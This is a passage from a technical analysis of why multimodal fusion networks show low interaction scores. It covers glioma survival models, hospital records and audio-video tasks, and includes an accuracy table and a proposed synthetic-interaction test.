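These differences are too small to support that conclusion. The biological percentages match test sets of 106 and 263 people, and if those were the sizes, each difference comes from a single person. The humour result is a difference of about 12 clips out of 1,058, which could also be chance.

**There may be too little data.** Wenderoth and colleagues' intermediate-fusion network reached an F1 of only 80.0 on the XOR of two noisy bits, even with 14,000 training samples. The glioma networks had about 460 patients and far more complicated inputs, so they would have had little chance of learning a slide pattern that mattered only in combination with one of 12,778 genes. This explanation is less convincing for the hospital records, where the interaction share for the diagnosis task was 1.2% despite 28,970 training samples and few variables.

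**Training may favour the easier modality.** When a network learns from two modalities at once, the one that is easier to learn can reduce the error so quickly that the other stays poorly trained. *MSCR* includes results that show how much this can cost. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Data and encoders | Video alone | Sound alone | Trained together | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted emotions, small encoders | 55.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 71.7 |
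| Acted emotions, pretrained encoders | 69.4 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 84.6 |
| Events in videos, small encoders | 45.7 | 62.6 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| Events in videos, pretrained encoders | 75.5 | 76.5 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| Actions in videos, small encoders | 38.5 | 30.3 | 47.7 | 52.8 |

Joint training scored 4 to 10 points lower than simple averaging, and in one case it scored lower than sound alone. A network that fails to use even additive evidence has probably not found the subtler interactions either, so a low interaction score for it would be weak evidence about the task.

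On the sentiment datasets, joint training instead beats the ensemble by 2 to 6 points, but this gain needn't come from synergy. Sound alone reached only 53.7% on MOSI, close to chance, so giving it the same weight as text lowers the ensemble's accuracy. A jointly trained model can learn to give sound less weight while remaining additive.

In the glioma networks, the slides account for 37–44% of the measured behaviour and the genes for 52–60%. Neither modality dominates, so this explanation fits these networks less well.

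**The measure may miss interactions.** Averaging over a dataset can hide the interactions of a rare class, as with the B-lymphocyte progenitors. It can also make interactions of opposite sign cancel out, although Swift and colleagues' version avoids this. Their encoders may also have discarded details that matter only in combination.

The glioma results could mean that the effects of slides and genes on survival are additive, or that the networks had too little data to learn an interaction. Testing more fusion designs on the same 575 patients won't show which explanation is right, but planting an artificial interaction in the data might. Researchers could keep the real slides and gene profiles, generate artificial survival times that depend on an XOR of one slide feature and one gene, and retrain the same networks. If InterSHAP stayed near 4% and concordance near 0.5, the networks could not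 have learned such a pattern from this many patients, and their low scores on the real survival times would be little evidence about the disease. If both rose sharply, the case for additivity would be much stronger.
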